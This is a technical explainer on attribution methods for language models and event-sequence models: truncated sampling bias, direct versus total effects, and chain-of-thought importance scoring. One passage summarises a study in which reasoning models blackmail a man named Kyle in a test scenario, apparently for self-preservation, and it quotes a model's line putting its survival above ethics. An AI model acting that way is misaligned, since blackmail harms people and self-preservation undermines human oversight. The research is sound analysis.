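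By Bayes' rule, A is also the logarithm of the factor by which the prompt token's probability changes once the response is known. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* gives an example in which Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters answered "When was the Cassini launched?" with "1997?" and some further text. The prompt's final question mark scored close to zero because the response hardly changed its probability, but the response greatly changed the probabilities of the alternatives. The model now favoured "in", which would have made the text read "launched in 1997?".

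A token can score near zero because the context almost determines it, as when A has a probability of 0.99, or because the response doesn't depend on it, even though it could easily have been different. The paper separates these cases using the token's entropy given the rest of the prompt, which is low in the first case. Across eight small models and seven prompts, most tokens with scores near zero had low entropy.

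GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the oldest models in the study, had more tokens with a score near zero and high entropy. The paper takes this as a sign that their training had not converged. That may be right for these two models, but such tokens aren't reliable evidence of incomplete training, because a well-trained model should also ignore arbitrary details, such as which of several similar surnames a character has.

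To check the scores against the models' behaviour, the researchers replaced each prompt token with its most probable alternatives, up to 90% of the total probability, and had the model write new responses. Replacing tokens with large positive or negative scores led to more varied responses and fewer exact repeats of the original, even when there were fewer alternatives to try. This is better evidence than a deletion test, because the altered prompts remain plausible. But the check isn't fully independent, because the alternatives come from the same probabilities as the scores. On six models and the same seven prompts, the score was better than or close to five other methods, including occlusion, LIME and ReAGent, in most cases.

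A negative score also helped the researchers repair a prompt. The Cassini prompt labelled its text "Passage", which the tokenizer splits into "Pass" and "age". The second piece had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence", as in "Sentence", above it. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer, beginning "The answer is 1997". The nonsense label "Passentence" produced the same answer.

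Splitting important words into multiple tokens also seems to lower their scores. Labels such as "Question" scored high when they were single tokens, while "Passage" scored lower in the models that split it, as did "Sentence" in GPT-Neo. The researchers report this pattern without explaining it, but redundancy would produce it, because each piece of a word makes the other easier to guess and so adds little once the other is known. Scoring the whole word as one unit would avoid the problem, but it would require averaging over every possible pair of tokens instead of every possible token.

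## How do top-k and top-p sampling change the score?

An autoregressive model gives every item in its vocabulary some probability, including thousands that would make no sense in a particular position. Programs that generate text usually sample only from the more likely items, which is called truncation, and some attribution methods choose replacements by the same rules. Truncation makes the replacements more plausible, but it also changes the average prediction used as the baseline, and therefore the score.

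### The rules

Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of candidates:

1. Sort the items by probability.
2. Keep the k most probable ones.
3. Divide their probabilities by their total, so that they sum to one again.
4. Draw from the result.

Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps a fixed share of the probability:

1. Sort the items by probability.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top until the total first reaches p.
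3. Keep every item counted so far, including the last, and rescale as before.
4. Draw from the result.

If five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two and rescales their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p with p = 0.8 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.75. The number of tokens top-p keeps varies with the model's confidence, from perhaps one when the next word is obvious to hundreds when it isn't.

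A third setting, temperature, reshapes the distribution without removing anything:

q(v) ∝ P(v)^(1/T)

A temperature T below 1 favours the likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, which approaches uniform as T grows. In the example, the first token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.35 at T = 2. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones at any temperature, but top-p may keep more or fewer. With p = 0.8, it keeps two tokens at T = 0.5 and four at T = 2.

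Some programs combine these rules in ways a user might not expect. Alibi, an open-source explanation library from Seldon, looks for "anchors", a few words that keep a classifier's prediction the same while the other words vary. Its sampler takes the 100 most likely words for each gap from a masked language model, leaving out word fragments and usually punctuation. By default, it then gives each of these words the same chance of being drawn. The temperature setting has no effect unless the user turns on sampling by probability.

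### Why truncate at all?

The main reason is that unlikely items can add up. Suppose a model of 29,100 fault codes gives each code outside its top 35 a probability of 1 in 100,000. Together, those codes would make up 29% of the draws. The model was also trained on few examples of such codes in these positions, so its response to them may be as unreliable as its response to a deleted word.

The other reason is noise. A few odd substitutes can change an average a lot, so two runs of the same analysis may disagree. If the sampler never draws those substitutes, the scores become more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, because the model may respond most strongly to the tokens that the sampler leaves out.

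### Five tokens

Suppose the target has probability 0.9 after any of the first three tokens and 0.1 after either of the last two. The last two tokens have a combined probability of 0.10, so the correct baseline is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The CMI, the expected information gain from seeing the token, is 0.146 nats.

Both truncation rules remove the last two tokens. The remaining tokens all give the same prediction, 0.9, so the baseline becomes 0.9 and the average score is zero. But if the observed token is the fourth, its information gain rises from 1.24 to 1.76 nats, because the baseline is further from its prediction of 0.1.

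| Sampling | Share of last two tokens | Baseline | Average score (nats) | Score if fourth token observed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 0.90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 0% | 0.90 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.029 | 1.64 |
| Full distribution | 10% | 0.82 | 0.146 | 1.24 |
| Temperature 2 | 22% | 0.73 | 0.260 | 0.88 |
| Uniform | 40% | 0.58 | 0.355 | 0.51 |

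As the sampler draws the last two tokens less often, the position's average score falls, while the score of an observed token from that pair rises because the token is more surprising. Under top-k, an analyst who reports the average would conclude that the position doesn't matter, even though the observed token's score could be the highest in the sequence.

The average in the table weights the scores by the same distribution used for the baseline. If the analyst truncates the baseline but weights the scores by the full distribution, the average is 0.176 nats instead of zero. A wrong baseline always makes the average score too high.

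Truncating both doesn't always lower the average either. Suppose only the second token lowers the target's probability to 0.1. The CMI is then 0.286 nats. Top-k with k = 2 raises the second token's share from a quarter to a third, which raises the CMI to 0.332 nats.

Drawing uniformly among the kept tokens, as Alibi does, distorts the score further. In the original example, top-k with k = 4 keeps the fourth token. If the sampler draws by probability, it picks that token 7% of the time and the average score is 0.111 nats. If it draws uniformly, it picks the token 25% of the time and the average score is 0.286 nats. The correct value lies between these two scores.

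An analyst can bound the error without running anything else. Let s be the total probability of the tokens that survive truncation. If the target is a probability, the correct baseline must lie between s times the truncated baseline and that product plus 1 − s. With k = 2, s is 0.75 and the truncated baseline is 0.9, so the correct baseline is between 0.675 and 0.925. Reporting s alongside the scores at least lets readers see how much probability was left out.

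Some analysts may want to ignore the tail because they only care how the model responds to ordinary substitutes. For them, a score of zero in the example is correct. But it no longer estimates the CMI, so they should describe it as a score restricted to the k most likely tokens.

### Drawing the original token again

Estimating CMI requires a sampler that can return the original token. If the observed token is the first of the five, the sampler returns it in half the draws, and its information gain is 0.025 nats. Excluding it and rescaling the other four lowers the baseline to 0.74 and raises the gain to 0.081 nats. If the observed token is the fourth, excluding it raises the gain from 1.24 to 1.55 nats.

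Excluding the observed token from the draws is reasonable when measuring the effect of a different token. Truncation, however, excludes some observed tokens and makes others more likely to be drawn. With k = 2, an observed token ranked first is redrawn 67% of the time instead of 50%, which makes it look less important. An observed token ranked fourth is never redrawn, as if the analyst had deliberately excluded it. Scores at two positions in the same prompt can therefore measure different things, depending only on whether truncation kept the observed token.

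Anyone who wants to exclude the original word should remove it before truncating, because otherwise top-k sampling with k = 1 may leave no candidates. Seldon's sampler doesn't exclude the original word, so some of the sentences it produces may be partly or wholly unchanged.

### How many draws are enough?

In the five-token example, the standard error of the baseline under full sampling is 0.24/√n, or 0.024 for 100 draws. Under either truncation rule, every draw gives 0.9, so the standard error is zero, but the baseline is always 0.08 too high. Full sampling has a typical error of 0.08 with nine draws and a smaller one with more, but an analyst who checks only whether the scores repeat from run to run will still prefer truncation.

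Small samples also behave like truncation. Ten draws from the full distribution miss both of the last two tokens 35% of the time, and the analyst then gets exactly the truncated results. A 95% chance of seeing a particular alternative at least once requires about 3/p draws, where p is the alternative's probability. That is about 30 draws for p = 0.1 and about 3,000 for p = 0.001.

The estimated CMI is also too low on average if the same draws supply both the baseline and the scores, because a baseline made from a few predictions lies closer to those predictions than the true baseline does. In the example, the average estimate is 0.066 nats with two draws, 0.127 with ten and 0.144 with 100, while the correct value is 0.146.

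Averages over histories (the events before the scored unit) don't have this bias when the model directly supplies both predictions for each history. Sampling four times as many histories then halves the error. But a sample can still miss rare histories. In the earlier example of a token that matters only after a warning code, the warning appeared in one history out of 100. A sample of 68 histories would miss it about half the time, and top-k or top-p sampling might exclude it entirely.

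### Correcting with weights

Importance weighting lets an analyst draw from one distribution and estimate an average over another. If the sampler uses Q and the average should use P, each result gets a weight:

average = (1/n) Σᵢ f(uᵢ) · P(uᵢ) / Q(uᵢ)

With uniform draws from the five tokens, the weights are 2.5, 1.25, 0.75, 0.35 and 0.15, and the expected result is the correct baseline of 0.82. This works only if Q can produce every token that P can. After truncation, the fourth and fifth tokens have zero probability under Q, so weighting cannot restore them. With k = 2, the remaining tokens each get a weight of 0.75 and the average becomes 0.675, as if the target could never follow the missing tokens.

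The weights can also add noise. In the example, uniform sampling with these weights needs about 12 times as many draws as full sampling for the same precision. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n fixes this. The estimate is then slightly biased in small samples but needs fewer than half as many draws as full sampling, because uniform sampling reaches the last two tokens more often. This advantage would disappear with a large vocabulary. Among 29,100 fault codes, uniform sampling would pick a code whose probability is 0.5 only once in 29,100 draws on average, and would then give it a weight of 14,550.

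For most purposes it is better to split the distribution. The analyst runs the model on each of the k likeliest tokens, then samples only from the rest:

baseline = Σ P(v) f(v) over the top k + (1 − s) · average of f over draws from the rest

With k = 2, the first part is 0.75 × 0.9, or 0.675. The remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.25 and an average prediction of 0.58, so they add 0.145, for a total of 0.82. For the same precision, this method needs the two exact runs plus a sixth as many draws as full sampling. It brings back the implausible substitutes, but only with the weight the model gives them.

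### Truncated histories in OSCAR and CARGO

Math, Schön and Lienhart (2025), in *One-Shot Multi-Label Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Event Sequences*, used both top-k and top-p sampling in OSCAR, a method for finding the fault codes behind each vehicle failure. OSCAR replaces the start of the log rather than the code it scores. It then compares the predicted failure probability before and after each later code, and averages the information gain over many altered logs. Truncation therefore limits the histories in which OSCAR tests a code.

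Their published code works as follows:

1. Run the event model once on the observed log to get a prediction at every position.
2. For each of the first c positions, keep the k most probable codes.
3. Among these, drop every code that takes the running total above p, but always keep the most probable one.
4. Rescale and draw a code for each position, N times over. The first position always holds a start marker.
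5. Leave the rest of the log as it was, run the failure model on all N versions and average the scores.

Step 3 is stricter than the usual rule because it drops the code that crosses the threshold. In the five-token example, p = 0.8 would leave two tokens instead of three.

Step 4 draws each code from the prediction given the observed codes before it, not the codes it has just drawn. Suppose a log begins with a low-voltage code followed by a sensor code. The sampler may replace the first with a door code and still draw a sensor code for the second position, because that prediction is based on the observed low-voltage code. The listing may also place each substitute one position early. In the paper's equations, the model's output at one position predicts the code at the next, but the listing puts the code drawn from that output at the same position. This is an error unless the model shifts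 its outputs internally.

Math and colleagues call their estimate unbiased because the sampler has "the same support" as the true distribution of histories, meaning it can produce every history that can occur. Top-k sampling with k = 35 can't do this when there are 29,100 codes. Even with full support, the estimate would need weights to be unbiased, as the uniform row in the table shows, but the code takes a plain average.

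The losses also compound across positions. OSCAR got its best results with c = 15, which leaves the sampler 14 positions to fill. If it keeps 80% of the probability at each, the histories it can produce would come up only about 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴) under the same position-by-position sampling without truncation. How much this changes the scores depends on whether the codes respond differently after the excluded histories, which hold the other 96% of the probability. Nobody has measured this.

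The top-p rule probably causes most of this loss. Math gives the event model's average loss on test data as 1.91 nats, which corresponds to an even choice among about seven codes. At a typical position, 35 candidates should therefore cover most of the probability, though the first few codes in a log may be harder to predict.

### OSCAR's comparison of sampling rules

Math and colleagues compared several rules on 4,000 logs with 205 failure types. They flagged a code as a cause if its score was at least three standard deviations above the average for that log and failure, then checked the flagged codes against rules written by engineers. F1 combines the share of flagged codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the method flags. Micro F1 pools all decisions, macro F1 counts every failure type equally, and weighted F1 counts common types more.

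| Histories | Micro F1 (%) | Macro F1 (%) | Weighted F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed history only | 14.1 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Observed codes in shuffled order | 18.2 | 13.8 | 19.2 |
| k = 20 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 29.3 |
| k = 35 | 26.6 | 24.1 | 29.3 |
| k = 35, T = 0.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 29.0 |
| k = 35, T = 1.2 | 26.6 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| k = 35, p = 0.8 | 28.8 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| k = 35, p = 0.9 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 29.3 |

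Sampling histories from the model clearly worked better than using the observed history alone, and shuffling the observed codes helped only a little. Math and colleagues suggest that sampling smooths the scores when a log has several failures. Part of the gap could come from the threshold, which they kept at three standard deviations for every rule. Scores from a single history probably have a different spread, so a different threshold might have suited them better.

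The comparison is much less informative about truncation, because it includes neither full sampling nor uniform sampling. Every rule that draws from the model keeps at most 35 codes per position. The differences among these rules are small and inconsistent. Adding p = 0.8 raised micro F1 by about two points, which is partly why the researchers chose that setting. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.2, which makes unlikely codes more common, improved macro F1 by 0.9 points and weighted F1 by 0.5. Both gains exceed the variation between runs, and the same pattern appeared with p = 0.9. This may mean that truncation hurts most for rare failures, which count as much as common ones in macro F1.

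These tests also can't show whether the scores are close to the true CMI. The threshold depends on the other scores in the same log, so halving every score would leave the flagged codes unchanged. Truncation would affect the results only if it changed some scores more than others.

Readers who want to reproduce the setting will find two default values of k. The sampling function defaults to k = 35, p = 0.8 and 64 draws, but the main function passes it k = 20 unless the user specifies otherwise. The comparison doesn't include k = 20 with p = 0.8.

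Math and Lienhart (2025), in *Towards Practical Multi-label Causal Discovery in High-Dimensional Event Sequences*, reused this sampler in CARGO, which combines the results from many vehicles into one list of causes for each failure. They give c = 15 for logs of up to 192 codes and print the same code. They say an appendix tests the sampling method, but it tests only the number of samples.

For both methods, the researchers repeated the analysis eight times with different numbers of histories. Using more histories made the results more consistent and improved F1, but the gains shrank until the scores levelled off. Running time grew in proportion to the number of histories. The researchers chose N = 68.

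### Sample sizes in TRACE and SEQ2CAUSE

TRACE and SEQ2CAUSE, which also look for links between events, describe their histories as simulations from the model. Neither paper gives a value of k, p or temperature for these simulations, or compares ways of drawing them. SEQ2CAUSE also repeats the proof in TRACE that treats the histories as observed. Both methods usually shorten the history to the first 20 events or the first tenth of the sequence, whichever is longer.

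The effect of the number of histories is better documented. Math and Lienhart tested TRACE with 2 to 400 histories on artificial sequences with 1,000 event types, in which an event could depend on the six before it. More histories mainly helped the method find links it had missed. The results did not change significantly beyond 256 histories, and Math found the same for SEQ2CAUSE. The main tests of both methods on artificial data used 128 histories, and a test with larger vocabularies used 64.

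Math also writes that above 64 histories, errors in the model's probabilities matter more than sampling error. This is plausible, but if the results keep changing up to 256, sampling error can't be negligible at 64. The figure of 256 is also specific to these artificial sequences. If a link appears only after a history with a probability of 0.001, a sample of 256 histories will miss it 77% of the time.

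Math found that two to four draws were generally enough for the random events that fill the positions between a possible cause and its effect. That test pooled evidence from 2,000 sequences, so noise in any one of them would largely average out. An analyst explaining a single log can't average across sequences and will probably need more draws.

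## Does an early input act directly or through the inputs after it?

An early input can change a prediction directly, or it can do so by changing later inputs, which are then called mediators. For example, a low-voltage code may raise the probability of a breakdown by itself, or only because it makes a second code more likely. Before analysts can score an early input, they have to decide what happens to the mediators when it changes. They can hold the later inputs fixed, have the model generate them again, or replace them with random ones.

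In a chain of two bits and a target, the measured effect of the first bit depends on how the analyst sets the second. Suppose the second bit copies the first with probability 0.95, and the target copies the second with probability 0.9. If the analyst holds the second bit at 1, the target is 1 with probability 0.9 whatever the first bit is, so the first bit has no effect. If the analyst regenerates the second bit after each change to the first, the target is 1 with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 when the first bit is 1, and 0.14 when it is 0. If a coin flip sets the second bit, the probability is 0.5 whatever the first bit is.

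Regeneration measures the total effect, which includes every route from the unit to the target. Holding the second bit fixed and randomising it both measure a direct effect, because neither lets the unit change what comes after it. These two methods can still give different results, as the table shows for two other rules. Under the first rule, the target is 1 with probability 0.9 if both bits are 1, and 0.1 otherwise. Under the second, an exclusive-or, the probability is 0.9 if the bits differ and 0.1 if they match. Each cell gives the target's probability as the first bit changes from 0 to 1.

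| Rule for the target | Second bit held at 1 | Second bit regenerated | Second bit random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the second bit | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.14 → 0.86 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Needs both bits | 0.10 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0.86 | 0.10 → 0.50 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

When the target needs both bits to be 1, the first bit's direct effect depends on where the analyst holds the second. Holding the second bit at 1 gives a shift of 0.8, holding it at 0 gives no shift, and randomising it gives the average, 0.4. When the target is the exclusive-or of the two bits, the first bit has a large direct effect, but its total effect is zero because the second bit usually changes with it and cancels the change.

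A developer who edits a prompt and runs the chatbot again will see the total effect. Finding out which earlier sentences a particular step of an existing answer relied on requires measuring the direct effect.

In a transformer, an early word's "direct" effect can still pass through the positions after it. The network computes an internal vector at each position from the text up to that point. If an analyst changes an early word and keeps the later words, the vectors at the later words still change and can carry the early word's influence forward. Keeping the later words fixed blocks only the influence that comes from changing which words follow.

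### Random events in between

Math and Lienhart chose random mediators for TRACE, and Math kept them in SEQ2CAUSE. Both methods look for direct links between events in a log. To test whether an event u affects a later target T, they fill the positions in between with events from a distribution Q, for example uniform draws from the whole vocabulary, and average the predictions:

P(T | do(M ~ Q), u, c) = average of P(T | c, u, m) over draws m from Q

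Here c is the history before u, and M stands for the events in between. The lagged information gain compares this average with the one obtained when u is also unknown:

D( P(T | do(M ~ Q), u, c) ‖ P(T | do(M ~ Q), c) )

This is Math's version. TRACE's definition puts the two distributions in the opposite order, so its score is not an information gain.

A log of 64 events has 2,016 pairs of an earlier and a later event. To avoid testing them one by one, both methods build a "staircase" of altered logs, in which each row keeps one more observed event than the row above:

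| Row | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | random | random | random |
| 1 | observed | random | random |
| 2 | observed | observed | random |
| 3 | observed | observed | observed |

Every row uses the same random events, so rows 1 and 2 differ only at position 2. Position 3 holds the same random event in both rows, so any difference between their predictions for position 4 must come from the second event. The model returns a prediction at every position of every row, so comparing two neighbouring rows gives the effect of one event on all later ones. 65 rows cover all 2,016 pairs of events, and a graphics processor can run them in parallel.

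The method passes the copying test. In the first row of the earlier table, it correctly gives the first bit a score of zero, since that bit acts only through the second.

For exclusive-or, the first bit's information gain is 0.368 nats whether the second bit is fixed at 0 or 1, but the two effects run in opposite directions. Averaging the predictions over a uniform second bit gives 0.5 whether or not the first bit is known, so the lagged information gain is zero. A perfect model and unlimited draws would not help, because the averaging cancels the effects before the KL divergence is computed.

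The diagram of the staircase in *TRACE* shows a different calculation, which takes the KL divergence within each set of random events and then averages the divergences. This version does detect the exclusive-or. In half of the sets, the random first bit differs from the observed one and the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats, so the average is 0.88. However, the score no longer estimates mutual information, because each comparison uses a single substitute for the event instead of an average over substitutes. In the copying chain, the second bit's score for the target would also be 0.88 nats, although its information gain is only 0.368. Implementers have to choose between the two calculations, and a threshold tuned for one will not suit the other.

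The artificial data that Math and Lienhart used to test TRACE would rarely expose the problem. In that data, each past event independently raises or lowers the scores of possible next events, so its effect doesn't reverse when another event changes, as it would under exclusive-or. Math's later benchmark adds a small neural network through which events can interact.

Uniform draws also dilute effects that depend on a particular mediator. Suppose a low-voltage code raises the probability of a breakdown code by 0.8, but only if an ignition code comes between them. A uniform draw from 29,100 codes almost never picks the ignition code, so the average shift is less than 0.00003. Uniform draws also create off-distribution inputs, since a run of ten random fault codes doesn't resemble a log from a real car. Drawing the intermediate events from the model, without including u's identity in its input,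 would give more natural logs and still keep u from influencing them.

According to Math, randomising the mediators separates direct from total effects, which Granger methods can't do without further assumptions. Granger methods test whether one event helps to predict another beyond what the rest of the past already reveals. The contrast seems too strong, because conditioning on the second bit also blocks the route through it, as the "held at 1" column shows for the copying rule. Randomising adds a score that doesn't depend on which events happened to occur.

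### Vehicle failures get a total effect

When the target is a failure at the end of the log, SEQ2CAUSE compares the predictions just before and just after each code, without randomising anything. Math argues that no intervention is necessary because failures cause nothing else in the log. That rules out the failure influencing earlier codes, but a code can still affect the failure through the codes that follow it. The prediction made just after a code already includes the effect of any later codes it tends to bring on, so the score measures a total effect, although Math describes the result as the direct causes of the failure.

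An early input that acts only through a later one can still rank above it. Treat the two bits as codes and the target as the failure, and suppose the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first bit is 1, the probability of failure rises from 0.5 to 0.86, an information gain of 0.288 nats. If the second bit is also 1, the probability rises to 0.9, a gain of only 0.007 nats. Averaged over all values, the first bit scores 0.288 and the second 0.080, even though the second is the only direct cause. A mechanic looking for the start of a chain of faults might prefer this ranking, but it is not a list of direct causes.

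### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Every sentence that a reasoning model writes before its answer (its chain of thought) can influence the answer through the sentences that follow. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured this total effect by regeneration:

1. Cut the reasoning just before a sentence and have the model finish it 100 times.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
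3. From the first set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. A second model turns sentences into vectors, and two sentences count as different if their similarity is below the median for all pairs.
4. Compute the KL divergence of the final answers in the second set from those in the first.

The result is called counterfactual importance. Step 3 serves the same purpose as excluding the original word when resampling a token. But if the context makes the sentence almost inevitable, very few of the 100 continuations remain. The distribution without the sentence also comes first in the divergence, so a single answer that appears only in that distribution makes the score infinite unless the analyst smooths the counts.

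An older approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. This leaves out the later reasoning, so it measures only how a sentence changes the immediate answer. One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose the model next proposes to check its answer by converting the number to decimal. If forced to answer right after that sentence, it would probably still say 20, and the sentence would score close to zero. If allowed to continue, it may do the conversion and find the error, which would give the sentence a high score.

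The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Each problem supplied one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, but plans and expressions of uncertainty, such as a sentence beginning "Wait", had the highest counterfactual importance. This makes sense because once a plan is in place, the model will do the necessary calculation in almost any continuation, so replacing one calculation changes little. But ten problems and one model are a small basis for a general claim about reasoning.

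Bogdan and colleagues also scored the effect of one sentence on a later one. When they regenerated the text after the earlier sentence, the score was the probability that the later sentence (or one close to it in meaning) appeared with the earlier one present, minus the probability with a different sentence in its place. For direct effects, they kept the whole text, blocked attention to the earlier sentence in every layer and head, and measured how much the predictions for later tokens changed.

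The two sets of scores agreed only weakly. Their rank correlation averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry indirect effects. Bogdan and colleagues take this agreement as support for both methods. The correlation should rise at short distances if one method measures total effects and the other measures direct effects. But even at 0.34, the methods disagree a lot about nearby sentences, and some of that disagreement may come from blocking attention, which was not done during the model's training.

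### Ideas that return after removal

When a sentence is removed, the model often writes the same idea again a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same, so the sentence looks unimportant. To account for this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly, intervening each time the idea came back. A sentence's resilience is the number of interventions needed before the idea stops returning. A modified score, counterfactual++ importance, compares the final outcomes when the sentence is present to those of continuations in which the idea never returns.

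They applied this to a test scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair, apparently to protect itself. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four large reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. A language model sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four interventions, fewer than any other type of sentence. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, much lower than that of sentences that planned the blackmail. If the chance of blackmail starts at 50%, a divergence that small corresponds to a shift of two to four percentage points. Two sets of 100 continuations from the same distribution, with two equally likely outcomes,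 would differ by about 0.01 nats by chance.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations, and that this challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Resampling a sentence leaves the threat to the model in the prompt, where it can still influence what the model writes. If the prompt already supplies the motive, a sentence stating it is redundant and will score near zero even if the motive matters a great deal. Removing the threat from the prompt would test more directly whether self-preservation drives the blackmail.

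A chain of thought that ends in blackmail nearly always contains a plan for it, so preventing every such plan prevents most blackmail almost by definition. A high score for plans therefore doesn't show that the first statement of the plan was decisive. The older score, which allows ideas to return, was roughly equal for all types of sentence.

The same study compared ways of inserting a new sentence, such as one expressing doubt about the blackmail. Some inserted sentences were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. For the rest, the researchers sampled many candidates from the same model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. These sampled sentences cut the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the other kinds mostly had effects close to zero.

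The immediate effects of sampled and handwritten sentences differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 67.4% of sampled sentences shifted the plan in the nearby text, compared with 64.7% of handwritten ones. Sampled sentences had no effect in 11.4% of cases, compared with 24.5% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that didn't fit. An analyst who uses a stock phrase to test the importance of doubt may therefore underestimate it.

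When a decision has only two outcomes, a sentence's score can be signed. In another experiment, a smaller model read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Each sentence's score was the probability of an invitation just after it minus the probability just before. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the scores over groups of similar sentences. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection. This averaging gives reliable scores for a type of remark, but not for a single remark.

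### Moving reasoning from one prompt to another

Regeneration measures the total effect of an early input, but not how much of it passes through the text in between. Macar and colleagues isolated that part with an experiment on misleading hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and found 40 on which the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer it named by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added its first sentence to the prompt without the hint, had the model complete the response 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

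Since the hint is no longer in the prompt, any remaining influence must be indirect, through the transplanted sentences. The opposite transplant, with the hint in the prompt and reasoning written without it, would measure the direct effect.

The hinted answer became more common as more sentences were moved over, usually gradually. Across all chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider.

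The rise in the hinted answer's probability is weaker evidence by itself than it seems. The experiment used chains of thought selected for ending in that answer, and any such chain will make the answer more likely as it nears its end, even if no hint was involved. A fair comparison would transplant chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The gradual shape of the rise and the missing "Waits" are more informative, because selecting chains by their answer is a less obvious explanation for them.

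### Scoring the reasoning as written

Regenerating text for every sentence takes a lot of compute. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the chain of thought as the model wrote it. Its method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt, reasoning and answer into units, removes one unit at a time, and measures the change in the average log-probability per token of every later unit. One run measures a removed unit's effect on all later units, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units. Because the later text stays fixed, the scores measure direct effects.

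Wei and colleagues describe the method as fitting a structural causal model, in which each unit's log-probability is a sum of contributions from the units before it. With one removal per unit and no penalty on the coefficients, the fit is exact, so the default method is occlusion with each later unit in turn as the target. Like occlusion in general, it can miss a unit's influence when another unit carries the same information, and chains of thought often repeat their intermediate results. A second version also removes random pairs of units, but this improved the test results only slightly.

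The test of AttriCoT covered four reasoning models and five datasets. It removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much the log-probability of the later unit fell. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. On grade-school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 231.0 for a Llama-based model, compared with 195.6 for the better version of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. The scores for Qwen3-8B were closer, at 166.6 and 161.3. AttriCoT scored higher in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. But the test may favor AttriCoT, because both remove units and measure log-probability, while the attention-blocking method does neither.

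The scores also show how much each step relies on the prompt. Relative to earlier reasoning, the prompt mattered most for the first steps, less for those that followed, and more again somewhere past the middle. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer they have found. But the direct effect understates the prompt's role throughout, because if one sentence copies a number from the question and a step two sentences later uses it, the question may get no score for that later step.

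### Chaining direct effects into a graph

CAGE, the method proposed in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tries to recover this lost influence without regenerating anything. It starts with direct scores from any attribution method, for each generated sentence and everything before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's incoming scores sum to one. It then multiplies the scores along every path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the paths. If the matrix A holds the direct scores, the totals are:

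Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Suppose an answer gets 0.3 of its score from prompt sentence 1 and 0.7 from an intermediate step, and the step gets 0.2 from sentence 1 and 0.8 from sentence 2. The usual procedure discards the step's share, leaving 0.3 for sentence 1 and nothing for sentence 2. CAGE gives sentence 1 a score of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and sentence 2 a score of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

Multiplying effects along paths can give the exact total effect. In the copying chain, the first bit moves the second bit's probability by 0.9, and the second moves the target's by 0.8. The product, 0.72, equals the target's total shift from 0.14 to 0.86. But CAGE's rescaling step discards effect sizes. Each bit has only one source with a positive score, so CAGE sets both links to 1 and gives the first bit a total of 1. The scores would be the same if the second bit copied the first with probability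 0.55, although the total effect would then be only 0.08. CAGE scores are best read as shares of the credit for an answer, since they don't measure how far the answer would move.

Dropping negative scores causes a different error. If a prompt sentence supports an answer directly but also leads to a step that makes the answer less likely, CAGE counts only the support. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative values make the totals unstable, and they report that relaxing either constraint made the explanations considerably less faithful. They also acknowledge that adding up paths assumes influence spreads linearly, which may not hold in a transformer.

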